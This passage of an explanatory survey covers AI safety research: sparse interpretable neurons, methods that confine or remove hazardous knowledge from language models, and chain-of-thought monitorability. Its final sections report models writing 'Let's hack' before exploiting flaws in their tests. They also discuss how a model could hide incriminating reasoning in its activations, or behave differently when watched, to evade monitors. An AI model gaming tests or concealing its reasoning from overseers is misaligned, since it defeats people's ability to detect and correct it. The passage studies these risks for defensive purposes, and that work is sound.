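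To score a neuron, a language model described it using the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 new examples. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in the sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model of equal loss and 0.667 in a dense model of equal width. The circuits were also small. In 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the predicted word, and the median was 12. But the program found these circuits by switching off everything else, so they could be misleading in the ways Drori described.

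The team trained 35 models with different widths and limits and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the number of channels. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels that out. A dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model. The sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 values before it can choose the top 8, so even if it skips the inactive neurons after that, its neuron layers need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's. This is a large increase, but far below the penalty for sparse weights. The results come from five-layer models trained on children's stories, so they don't show whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

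### Experts designed to be readable

A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a small router picks a few experts to run for each token. Many large models already do this to save compute. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that ordinary experts are not designed for interpretability and that their active units still respond to several things.

Some designs try to make the experts themselves interpretable. Monet, from 2024, has 262,144 experts per layer, so that each can specialise narrowly. It builds them by pairing 512 first halves with 512 second halves, which takes far fewer parameters than storing every expert separately. Monet also lets developers switch off the experts associated with a subject, which is closer to removing knowledge than to reading it. MoE-X, from 2025, limits activity within each expert and sends tokens to the experts likely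 to have the fewest active neurons. It predicted text better than GPT-2, a weak baseline, and its neurons scored higher on interpretability than features from a sparse autoencoder.

Another design reduces each expert to a single linear neuron that a gate switches on or off. Models with these layers predicted text better than models with ordinary neuron layers at equal compute. In a small case study, researchers could trace the layers' role in recalling facts without training a second network to interpret them. If results like these hold in large models, some activation sparsity could be possible without reducing ability.

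### Ordinary neurons may already be readable

The case for all these designs assumes that the neurons of ordinary models are hard to understand. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had worked on some of the early research that convinced the field that neurons are hard to understand.

The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. It also argues that many apparently unrelated responses share a history. For example, one neuron first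 detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

In the essay's image-model experiment, architectural changes made neurons easier to interpret as a side effect. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were originally easy to interpret. After changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job for a neuron.

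Other evidence supports this. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Even a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can have a single effect on the output. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel.

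In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts for each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Loss rose by only 2.9%. Even that rise may matter, because at the rate loss fell with compute in Madsen and colleagues' small next-token models, it is equivalent to losing nearly 40% of the training compute. The weak activations could also support rare behaviours that matter to an overseer but have little effect on average loss.

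inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person may be able to read any one of these neurons and still be unable to follow all those involved in a single prediction.

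### Is sparsity still worth paying for?

The new findings raise the baseline that a sparse design has to beat. They most weaken the case for activation sparsity, whose main benefit is readable neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' dense neurons scored only 0.605, but a small language model described them from the passages that activated them most, a kind of method that Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap consider inadequate. A fairer test would apply the newer methods to a sparse and a dense model of equal loss. If the dense model's score rose to 0.8, for instance, few developers would accept layers eight times as wide for the remaining gain.

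Ordinary neurons have also proved useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods. A developer who needs only a detector or a steering direction therefore has little reason to make a model sparse.

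Even readable neurons can have thousands of connections each, so weight sparsity has the separate benefit of reducing that number. The quote-closing circuit is convincing because it has so few edges that a person can check them all. None of the findings about ordinary neurons allows such a complete check, but weight sparsity takes 100 times the compute, so it is practical only in small models made for research.

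Small sparse models can also help researchers check the tools they use on ordinary models. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, the true components of each layer's output are known, so the team could test whether standard tools recover them. They gave a sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct limit on how many could be active. Its closest matches to the true neurons' output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

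## Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed or edited

Sparse training makes a model's parts easier to trace, but researchers still have to work out afterwards what each part does. Developers can also choose before training which parameters will store a subject, then delete those parameters to remove the model's knowledge of it. This would suit material with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology papers. Refusals and output classifiers protect less because, as Anthropic points out, they leave the knowledge in the model, and a determined attacker may get past them. Filtering the papers out of the training data gives stronger protection, but it leaves vaccine researchers without a useful model.

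### Gradient routing

At each training step, a program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would change the loss on the current text. In ordinary training, any text can update any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limit what each text can update by placing a mask, m, on selected activations:

masked activation = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

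Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The masked activation equals a whatever the value of m, so the mask doesn't change the model's prediction. If m is 1, training on the text updates the weights that produced the activation as usual. If m is 0, no gradient reaches those weights through this activation.

The team trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next word was "California", the masks blocked the gradient on every channel but one in layers 6–18. After training, the tokens closest to that channel included "California" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had routed only "California". Adding a number to this channel made the model write about California. A developer can apparently assign a concept to a known location in the model with very few labels, but the team showed sample outputs and did not report correction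 or disruption rates.

The team then tested removal in a 700-million-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired it with 32 training steps on web text, then retrained it on two biology examples. Loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Most of the biology increase remained when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the loss, so the neurons had stored more than knowledge of those words.

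In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer an explanation for the initial damage. They trained a model in which repeated stories could update only one set of neurons and all other stories could update only the rest. Removing the first set did more harm the longer training went on. Both sets were active whenever the model made a prediction, so each adapted to the other even though they learned from different text. The model also learned more slowly than an ordinary one, because no neuron in the affected layers could learn from all the stories.

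### Rules for selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* presents a variant called selective gradient masking, which trains the model to work without the removable part. The developer reserves a few neurons and an attention head in each layer for the hazardous subject. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, each with its own rule.

| Text | Making the prediction | Learning from it | Parameters that change |
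|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently hazardous | Whole model active | Program discards the gradients of ordinary parameters | Reserved only |
| Confidently ordinary | Reserved parameters set to zero | As usual | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | As usual | Both |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently. The rule for ordinary text gives the model practice in this condition.

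The rule for hazardous text also differs from Cloud and colleagues' method, which blocks gradients at activations and so changes the learning signal for every earlier parameter that affects those activations. Selective masking calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those of the ordinary parameters, so the reserved parameters get an undistorted signal. It also prevents hazardous text from updating some output weights that the earlier method did not protect.

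### Why unlabelled text tends to update the reserved parameters

If the classifier misses a virology paper, training on that paper can update the whole model. Filtering would do nothing to confine what the model learns from it, but with gradient routing, much of that knowledge still ends up in the reserved parameters. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a model must produce an output of 1 to predict a virology term, and the output is the sum of an ordinary part r and a reserved part f. The loss is half the squared error:

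L = ½(1 − r − f)²

The gradient raises r (the ordinary part) and f (the reserved part) equally, by an amount proportional to the remaining error. If both start at 0, each reaches 0.5, and deleting the reserved part removes half of the knowledge. If labelled papers have already raised f to 0.9 while r is still 0, the remaining error on an unlabelled paper is 0.1, which the two parts split evenly. The ordinary part then stops at 0.05, so deletion removes 95% of the knowledge.

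The reserved neurons respond to the unlabelled paper because they already detect its subject. They help predict the paper's text, which leaves the ordinary parameters with less to learn.

*Beyond Data Filtering* looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the reserved parameters more than the ordinary ones, relative to their size, while English text changed the ordinary ones more. But the ordinary parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in those parameters. The direction of the updates probably matters too.

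The study also measured leakage, the share of unlabelled hazardous text that effectively reaches the ordinary parameters:

leakage = hazardous tokens that would give an ordinary model the same forget loss / unlabelled hazardous tokens

In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the missed amount. This ratio, called leakage, is 100% for filtering by definition. With deletion, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging because larger models can learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

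### Removing Spanish and biology

The largest bilingual model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, selective masking removed Spanish almost as well as perfect filtering did, while a filter that missed the same 1% left the model with noticeably more Spanish. However, masking made the model worse at English, with a loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. If the classifier caught every Spanish story, filtering removed Spanish just as well as masking and left the model better at English.

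The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The team wanted to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, so they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for it. For comparison, a weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

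The table converts each model's final loss into compute. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The penalties for the filters are negative on general topics because the team used the saved compute to train on more text about those topics.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general topics |
|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 38% | 5% |
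| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |

The paper also reports a general penalty of 6%. The biology penalty was 99% for selective masking and 95–96% for the filters. Selective masking therefore removed the most biology while keeping more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but it was the only method that worsened general knowledge.

The team then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

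| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 92 million |

RMU is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. With the strict filter as the reference, selective masking reaches 100% and RMU only 14%, against a sample requirement of 80%.

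Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning could come from it being worse in general. To test this, the team compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early so that their general loss matched. The masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, then at about the same rate, so evidently some of the biology was easy to recover but most of it was not.

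Selective masking could in principle give trusted users the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. But with the settings above, even the complete model had an 85% penalty on biology, because labelled biology could train only a tiny part of the network. Looser masking and more reserved neurons cut that penalty to 30%. With these changes, the penalty after deleting the reserved neurons was 88%, so the developer accepted less thorough removal to get a useful model for trusted users.

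### Separate modules for several subjects

A developer may want to give virologists one subject and security researchers another. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train one model with a removable module for each subject. Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of neurons next to the ordinary ones in every layer:

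layer output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on:

- For text on a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are both active. The text always updates the module and, with a set probability, the core and other shared parameters too.
- For ordinary text, the core is active and always learns. With another set probability, the program also switches on a random module, which makes the core less sensitive to whether modules are present.

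The main experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a restricted subject updated the core half the time. This rule is much looser than selective masking, and it lets the model learn the subject well while the module is on.

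GRAM's results were close to those of five separately filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of their total training compute. It added at most 10% to the active parameters in the neuron layers. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, GRAM did as well on ordinary topics as a normal model trained with 94% of the compute, while filtering did as well as one trained with 96%.

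When all the training text was labeled, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The team trained a model on ordinary text, froze it, and added a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each restricted subject. A developer with reliable labels may therefore not need to change how the core is trained. However, switching on all the adapters at once harmed performance, while GRAM's modules worked well together. GRAM also retained less knowledge of the removed subjects when half of the training text had no label.

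| Method, with half the text labelled | Knowledge left, as a share of ordinary training compute |
|---|---|
| GRAM | 60% |
| Filtering | 85% |
| Adapters | 85% |

Part of any score on a removed subject comes from general English and biology, so even 60% may not mean the removal failed. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that scores on removed subjects fell as models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language from text on a subject, while larger ones learn more of what is specific to it.

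Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per removed subject, far fewer than the Wikipedia models needed to relearn biology, so the test can't show how a determined attacker would fare. They also trained only one model of each type at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to the training settings. They call the research preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

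### Moving knowledge after pretraining

All these methods act while the model is first learning a subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove:

1. For each expert, a program measures how often the router picks it for hazardous text and subtracts how often the router picks it for ordinary text. It copies the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer.
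2. The program scales down the original versions of those experts, so that they compete less with the copies.
3. In further training, hazardous text can update only the new experts, and ordinary text only the original ones. Both update the router, and two extra losses teach it to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text elsewhere.
4. The developer removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.
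5. The developer puts the new experts back for post-training and removes them again before release.

The subtraction in step 1 avoids copying experts that are picked often for all kinds of tokens. For example, an expert picked for 6% of hazardous tokens and 1% of ordinary ones scores 5 points, so it is a better choice than one picked for 9% and 8%, which scores 1.

The team applied REX to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Moving biological knowledge took 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of ordinary text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. In this run, the copied experts did not change after the copying. The separation came from the copying, the new routing and the gradual loss of hazardous knowledge from the original experts.

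Removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 83.2% to 62.9%. The cleanup lowered it further, to 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they still held most of the knowledge. General ability, measured by MMLU, fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the cleaned-up model without the new experts. The loss of less than 3 points given in the paper's abstract is the difference between the model with and without its new experts, after REX had already lowered the score.

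The team then fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science text.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU, tuned separately | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX's cleanup step alone | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| REX, experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
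| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning and then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

This ablation, which tests parts of the method separately, shows why a low score immediately after unlearning can be misleading. The cleanup step alone lowered the score to 41.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that reduction. Removing the experts as well made the reduction last longer. Keeping the experts attached during fine-tuning helped further, probably because they absorbed updates that would otherwise have restored the knowledge elsewhere.

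The 42.8% applies only to fine-tuning by the original developer, who still has the removable experts, which someone who downloads the released model would lack. The closest test of what a downloader could do is the version whose score rose to 63.0%, more than halfway back to the original, without any attempt to teach it biology. An attacker who trained the model on virology papers could presumably raise the score further.

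### What REX implies for planning

REX weakens the case that developers must plan removal before pretraining. A developer could choose a new subject to remove from an existing model without training another from scratch. This flexibility could be worth some loss in reliability, because later testing might reveal a danger nobody had considered.

But removing the new experts left 62.9% accuracy in the rest of Qwen3.5, and most of the remaining reduction came from RMU. An experiment on another model, Intern-S2, helps explain why. Accuracy after removal was still 68.4% with only the gradient rule for hazardous text, and 64.3% with all of REX's relocation measures. Blocking new hazardous knowledge from the ordinary experts does little to remove the hazardous knowledge they already contain, and some hazardous knowledge is in attention layers, which REX does not move.

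Nobody has compared REX with selective masking or GRAM on the same model and data, so it is unclear how much planning ahead would improve removal. The architecture still matters because REX needs a model with separate experts, though many large models already have them.

An overseer could also use the router's weight on the new experts as a rough signal that the model is drawing on a restricted subject. After relocation, the router gave these experts 65–76% of its weight on hazardous biology text in the three models tested, and at most about 20% on ordinary text. The weight was only 35–47% on cybersecurity text, so the signal would need separate testing for each subject.

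### Correcting a fact

Changing one fact requires a more precise method than removing a whole subject. When a country gets a new prime minister, the model's answer about who holds the office should change and the rest of its knowledge should stay the same. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT do this by changing selected weights after training.

These edits may work partly by overriding the old fact instead of replacing it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT both produce unusually strong attention in later layers. Switching off a small set of weights, chosen by training on a single edited layer, largely removed this pattern and counteracted the edits.

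A model can instead learn to look facts up. Zhao and colleagues proposed pretraining of this kind in 2025. When the text states a fact, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the training example includes a request to an external database for Curie's birthplace, and the database supplies the answer. The training loss leaves out the looked-up words:

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except looked-up values

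The model learns when to query the database and how to use the result, but training doesn't directly reward it for memorising "Warsaw". A developer can correct the fact by editing one database entry, which anyone can inspect beforehand.

If the database lacks an entry, the model may be unable to answer a question that an ordinary model would have answered from memory. Someone also has to mark the facts in the training text, and each database request adds tokens and delay. The model can still learn a fact from unmarked mentions of it. The method suits names, dates and places, but an understanding of how viruses spread or a habit of deceiving people is hard to store as a database entry.

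Gradient masking may also work at this scale. Roland and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan that uses sparse masks to confine a large number of individual facts, though so far at only one model size.

### Withdrawing documents

A developer may also need to withdraw particular documents, for instance because they contain private information or their owner has revoked permission. This is difficult because a model learns both a document's exact wording and general skills that it also learns from many other documents. Ghosal and colleagues designed memorisation sinks to separate the two.

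In the main small-scale setup, 70% of the neurons in each layer of neurons are active for every document, and the other 30% are sinks. Each document has an identifier that switches on the same sinks, about a third of them, every time the document appears. General patterns recur across documents, so the shared neurons keep learning them. A document's exact wording doesn't recur elsewhere, so training on other text tends to erase it from the shared neurons. The sinks retain it because fewer other documents use the same combination of sinks. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

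The tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text mixed with some repeated stories. An ordinary model's loss was far lower on the repeated stories than on new ones, a sign of memorisation. Removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap. Loss on new stories was about the same as in ordinary training and no worse than when the model saw each story only once, so the method reduced capability little in these tests. In smaller models, the loss on new text rose more.

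Closing half the gap is not enough to support a legal promise that a document has been removed, and the team did not test whether an attacker could extract what remains. The method also requires repeated copies of a document to share an identifier. It tolerated identifier errors in 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 2 billion tokens, little more than one per parameter.

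SISA training, an older approach from 2021, gives a stronger guarantee of removal. It divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, as Cloud and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. If there are 20 equal parts and someone withdraws a document, the developer can drop one model or retrain it on the rest of its 5% of the data. The other 19 models can't contain any trace of the document because they never trained on it. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the text, and answering a question means running all 20. This would severely handicap language models, whose ability depends on one network learning from a great deal of text.

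FlexOlmo, a design from 2025, reduces this handicap by giving all data owners the same starting point, an expert trained on public data. Each owner then trains another expert separately, without handing over the data, and the developer combines the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. An owner who wants to withdraw can have their expert switched off.

FlexOlmo's developers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time, on 31 tasks. Adding the data owners' experts to the public one improved performance by an average of 41% in relative terms. The combined model also outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained with the same compute and unrestricted access to the data. By that measure the design did not reduce capability, although running 20 billion active parameters takes far more compute than running the public expert alone. Only whole experts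 can be withdrawn, so removing one document from an owner's collection would still mean retraining that owner's expert.

### Choosing what to confine

Before any of these methods can confine a target, a developer has to name it and collect examples of it. This is feasible for virology or a publisher's archive, but much harder for a behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Absorption helps when labels miss some examples of a known subject, but the developer still needs enough examples to make the reserved parameters specialise in that subject.

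Cloud and colleagues confined a behaviour in a simple game where an agent moved around a grid and could reach a diamond or a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached in only some of the games. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see the outcome and to seek nearby ghosts when they could not. Gradient routing put reaching diamonds and reaching ghosts in separate modules. Using only the diamond module gave good results with just 5% of outcomes visible, about as good as the other methods achieved with 30%. The agent had only two goals, both known in advance, so the result is still far from finding deception in a language model.

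Subjects also overlap, so removing biology from the Wikipedia model weakened medicine and chemistry too. In REX's biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the score. Some of this loss is unavoidable, but a developer who reports only the average score could hide a large loss for the users who most need the subject.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from related subjects or from papers in its prompt, as it can after filtering. Roland and colleagues reply that the model would still need more computation, because it may have to read millions of tokens of virology first. That is a bigger obstacle for a casual user than for a well-funded group with access to the papers.

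Most of the evidence for confining knowledge during pretraining comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and GRAM's largest had 5 billion. FlexOlmo is larger, but it separates data by owner and has not been shown to isolate a dangerous ability. Selective masking and GRAM were also evaluated mainly by prediction loss, which can't establish whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. REX used question-and-answer tests on much larger models, but it moved knowledge those models had already learned.

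## Choosing an architecture that reasons in readable text

An overseer who reads what a model writes on its way to an answer can look for plans that nobody anticipated, whereas developers who confine a model's knowledge must decide in advance what to confine. Most leading models work through hard problems in such text, called a chain of thought, and developers use other language models to read it and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI judged in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

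This access point is an unintended by-product of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models. A developer can lose it by choosing a different design.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer passes each token through its layers from bottom to top. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what the same layer or higher layers computed, so information only moves upward. At the top, the model picks a token, and only that token returns to the bottom for the next pass.

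Suppose a model must apply a fixed scrambling rule to a number 200 times, each time starting from the previous result, and each application takes one layer. A 60-layer model can apply the rule 60 times in one forward pass. It then has to write down the number it has reached and continue from there, so it writes at least three intermediate results before the answer.

Many long tasks don't need a long sequence of steps, because they can be done in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but only 10 rounds if the model adds pairs simultaneously. But according to complexity theory, some problems, including a standard form of planning, probably have no such shortcut.

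*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to argue that reading a model's reasoning can help people oversee it. If a task needs enough steps in sequence, the model must do part of its reasoning in text. People can usually understand that text because pretraining teaches the model to use words roughly as people do.

### Architectures that can reason without writing

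Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the top layer's activations back into the bottom layer instead of turning them into a token. The model can repeat this for many steps before it writes anything.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers before producing each token. They report that extra repetitions dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks, but call the model a proof of concept. Looping also saves memory because, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, it adds nothing to the model's context, unlike written reasoning and Coconut's hidden steps.

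A third design keeps the text but makes it less necessary. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a model that combines each new token with the top layer's activations from the previous step and takes both as input. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the activations are thousands of numbers. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained this way on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The feedback added less than 1% to the compute for writing each token. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept intermediate results in their activations.

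Wang and colleagues added the feedback only late in pretraining, and the method can start from an ordinary checkpoint. A developer who starts with a readable architecture could therefore still abandon it near the end of the run.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable step, such as a written token. It measures how much a model can compute between readable points.

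To calculate it, they break the computation into operations on at most two numbers and count operations that can run simultaneously as one step. Take a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the neuron's formula, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four products in pairs (2) and applies the formula (1), which takes 4 steps.
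- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which takes 3 steps.

The depth is 9. A cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps, so published figures for real models are upper bounds.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d activations per layer and a text of S tokens, with logarithms rounded up:

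depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For a model with 60 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Here is that model next to a hypothetical one that loops through the same 60 layers 100 times before writing.

| | Writes after every pass | Loops 100 times, then writes |
|---|---|---|
| Layers run in sequence | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens written | 100 | 1 |
| Layers between tokens | 60 | 6,000 |
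| Opaque serial depth | 4,920 | 492,000 |

Both models do the same amount of sequential work, but the second gives a monitor one token to read instead of 100. The number of loops matters more than the looping itself, because two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, which would be an unremarkable depth.

### Depth in real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used an automated calculator for two newer models. On Gemma 3, such a calculator gave figures about 28% higher than the hand calculations, so the two groups of rows are not directly comparable.

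| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma refines its text over up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and activations from one step to the next. It is 1.1 times as deep as the matching Gemma 4 model if those intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times as deep if they don't. Choosing between these figures requires a judgement about interpretability that the depth formula doesn't provide.

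Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose counting tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-made material, if it can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, and if nobody has since modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Without the last condition, a developer could translate activations into text and back and call the result written reasoning.

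Under this rule, running Coconut for 1,000 steps makes a model 1,000 times as deep. A memory that stores activations, or a group of agents that exchange them, can also form long, opaque chains of computation. Diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps stay shallow, although the team suspects these models' reasoning would be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning.

The team's basic operations differ slightly from Google's. By its count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. The looping model in the example would be about 29 times as deep as that. The measure has flaws. The team attributes the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a fault in the definition, but considers that of Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, somewhat concerning.

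### What the text may leave out

Low opaque depth forces a model to write something during long reasoning, but not necessarily everything a monitor needs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues distinguish between the necessity of thinking out loud and the propensity to do so. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests, but it is unclear how much of this they needed to write and how much they wrote out of habit. Habit is weaker protection because training could remove it, or a model could override it when it knows someone is watching.

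Even on a hard task, a model could write out harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. The authors think the most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require extended reasoning, but they leave the question open. Some dangerous actions need little thought, and as models become able to do more in a single forward pass, fewer tasks will need written reasoning.

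Post-training can also make the reasoning text less informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. Rewarding reasoning for being short or looking safe may teach the model to leave things out. Training on final answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the answers and the reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the resulting failures into three kinds: the text omits the relevant information, the text includes it but is hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. A better monitor can fix only the third kind and perhaps some of the second.

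*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a single score by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% and passes 80% scores 0.72. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes ratings that take less computation. They measure the text's legibility and its coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning the text includes.

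### Measurements in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, it released GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a wider decline in the models it tests before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

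凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from three of the institute's tests:

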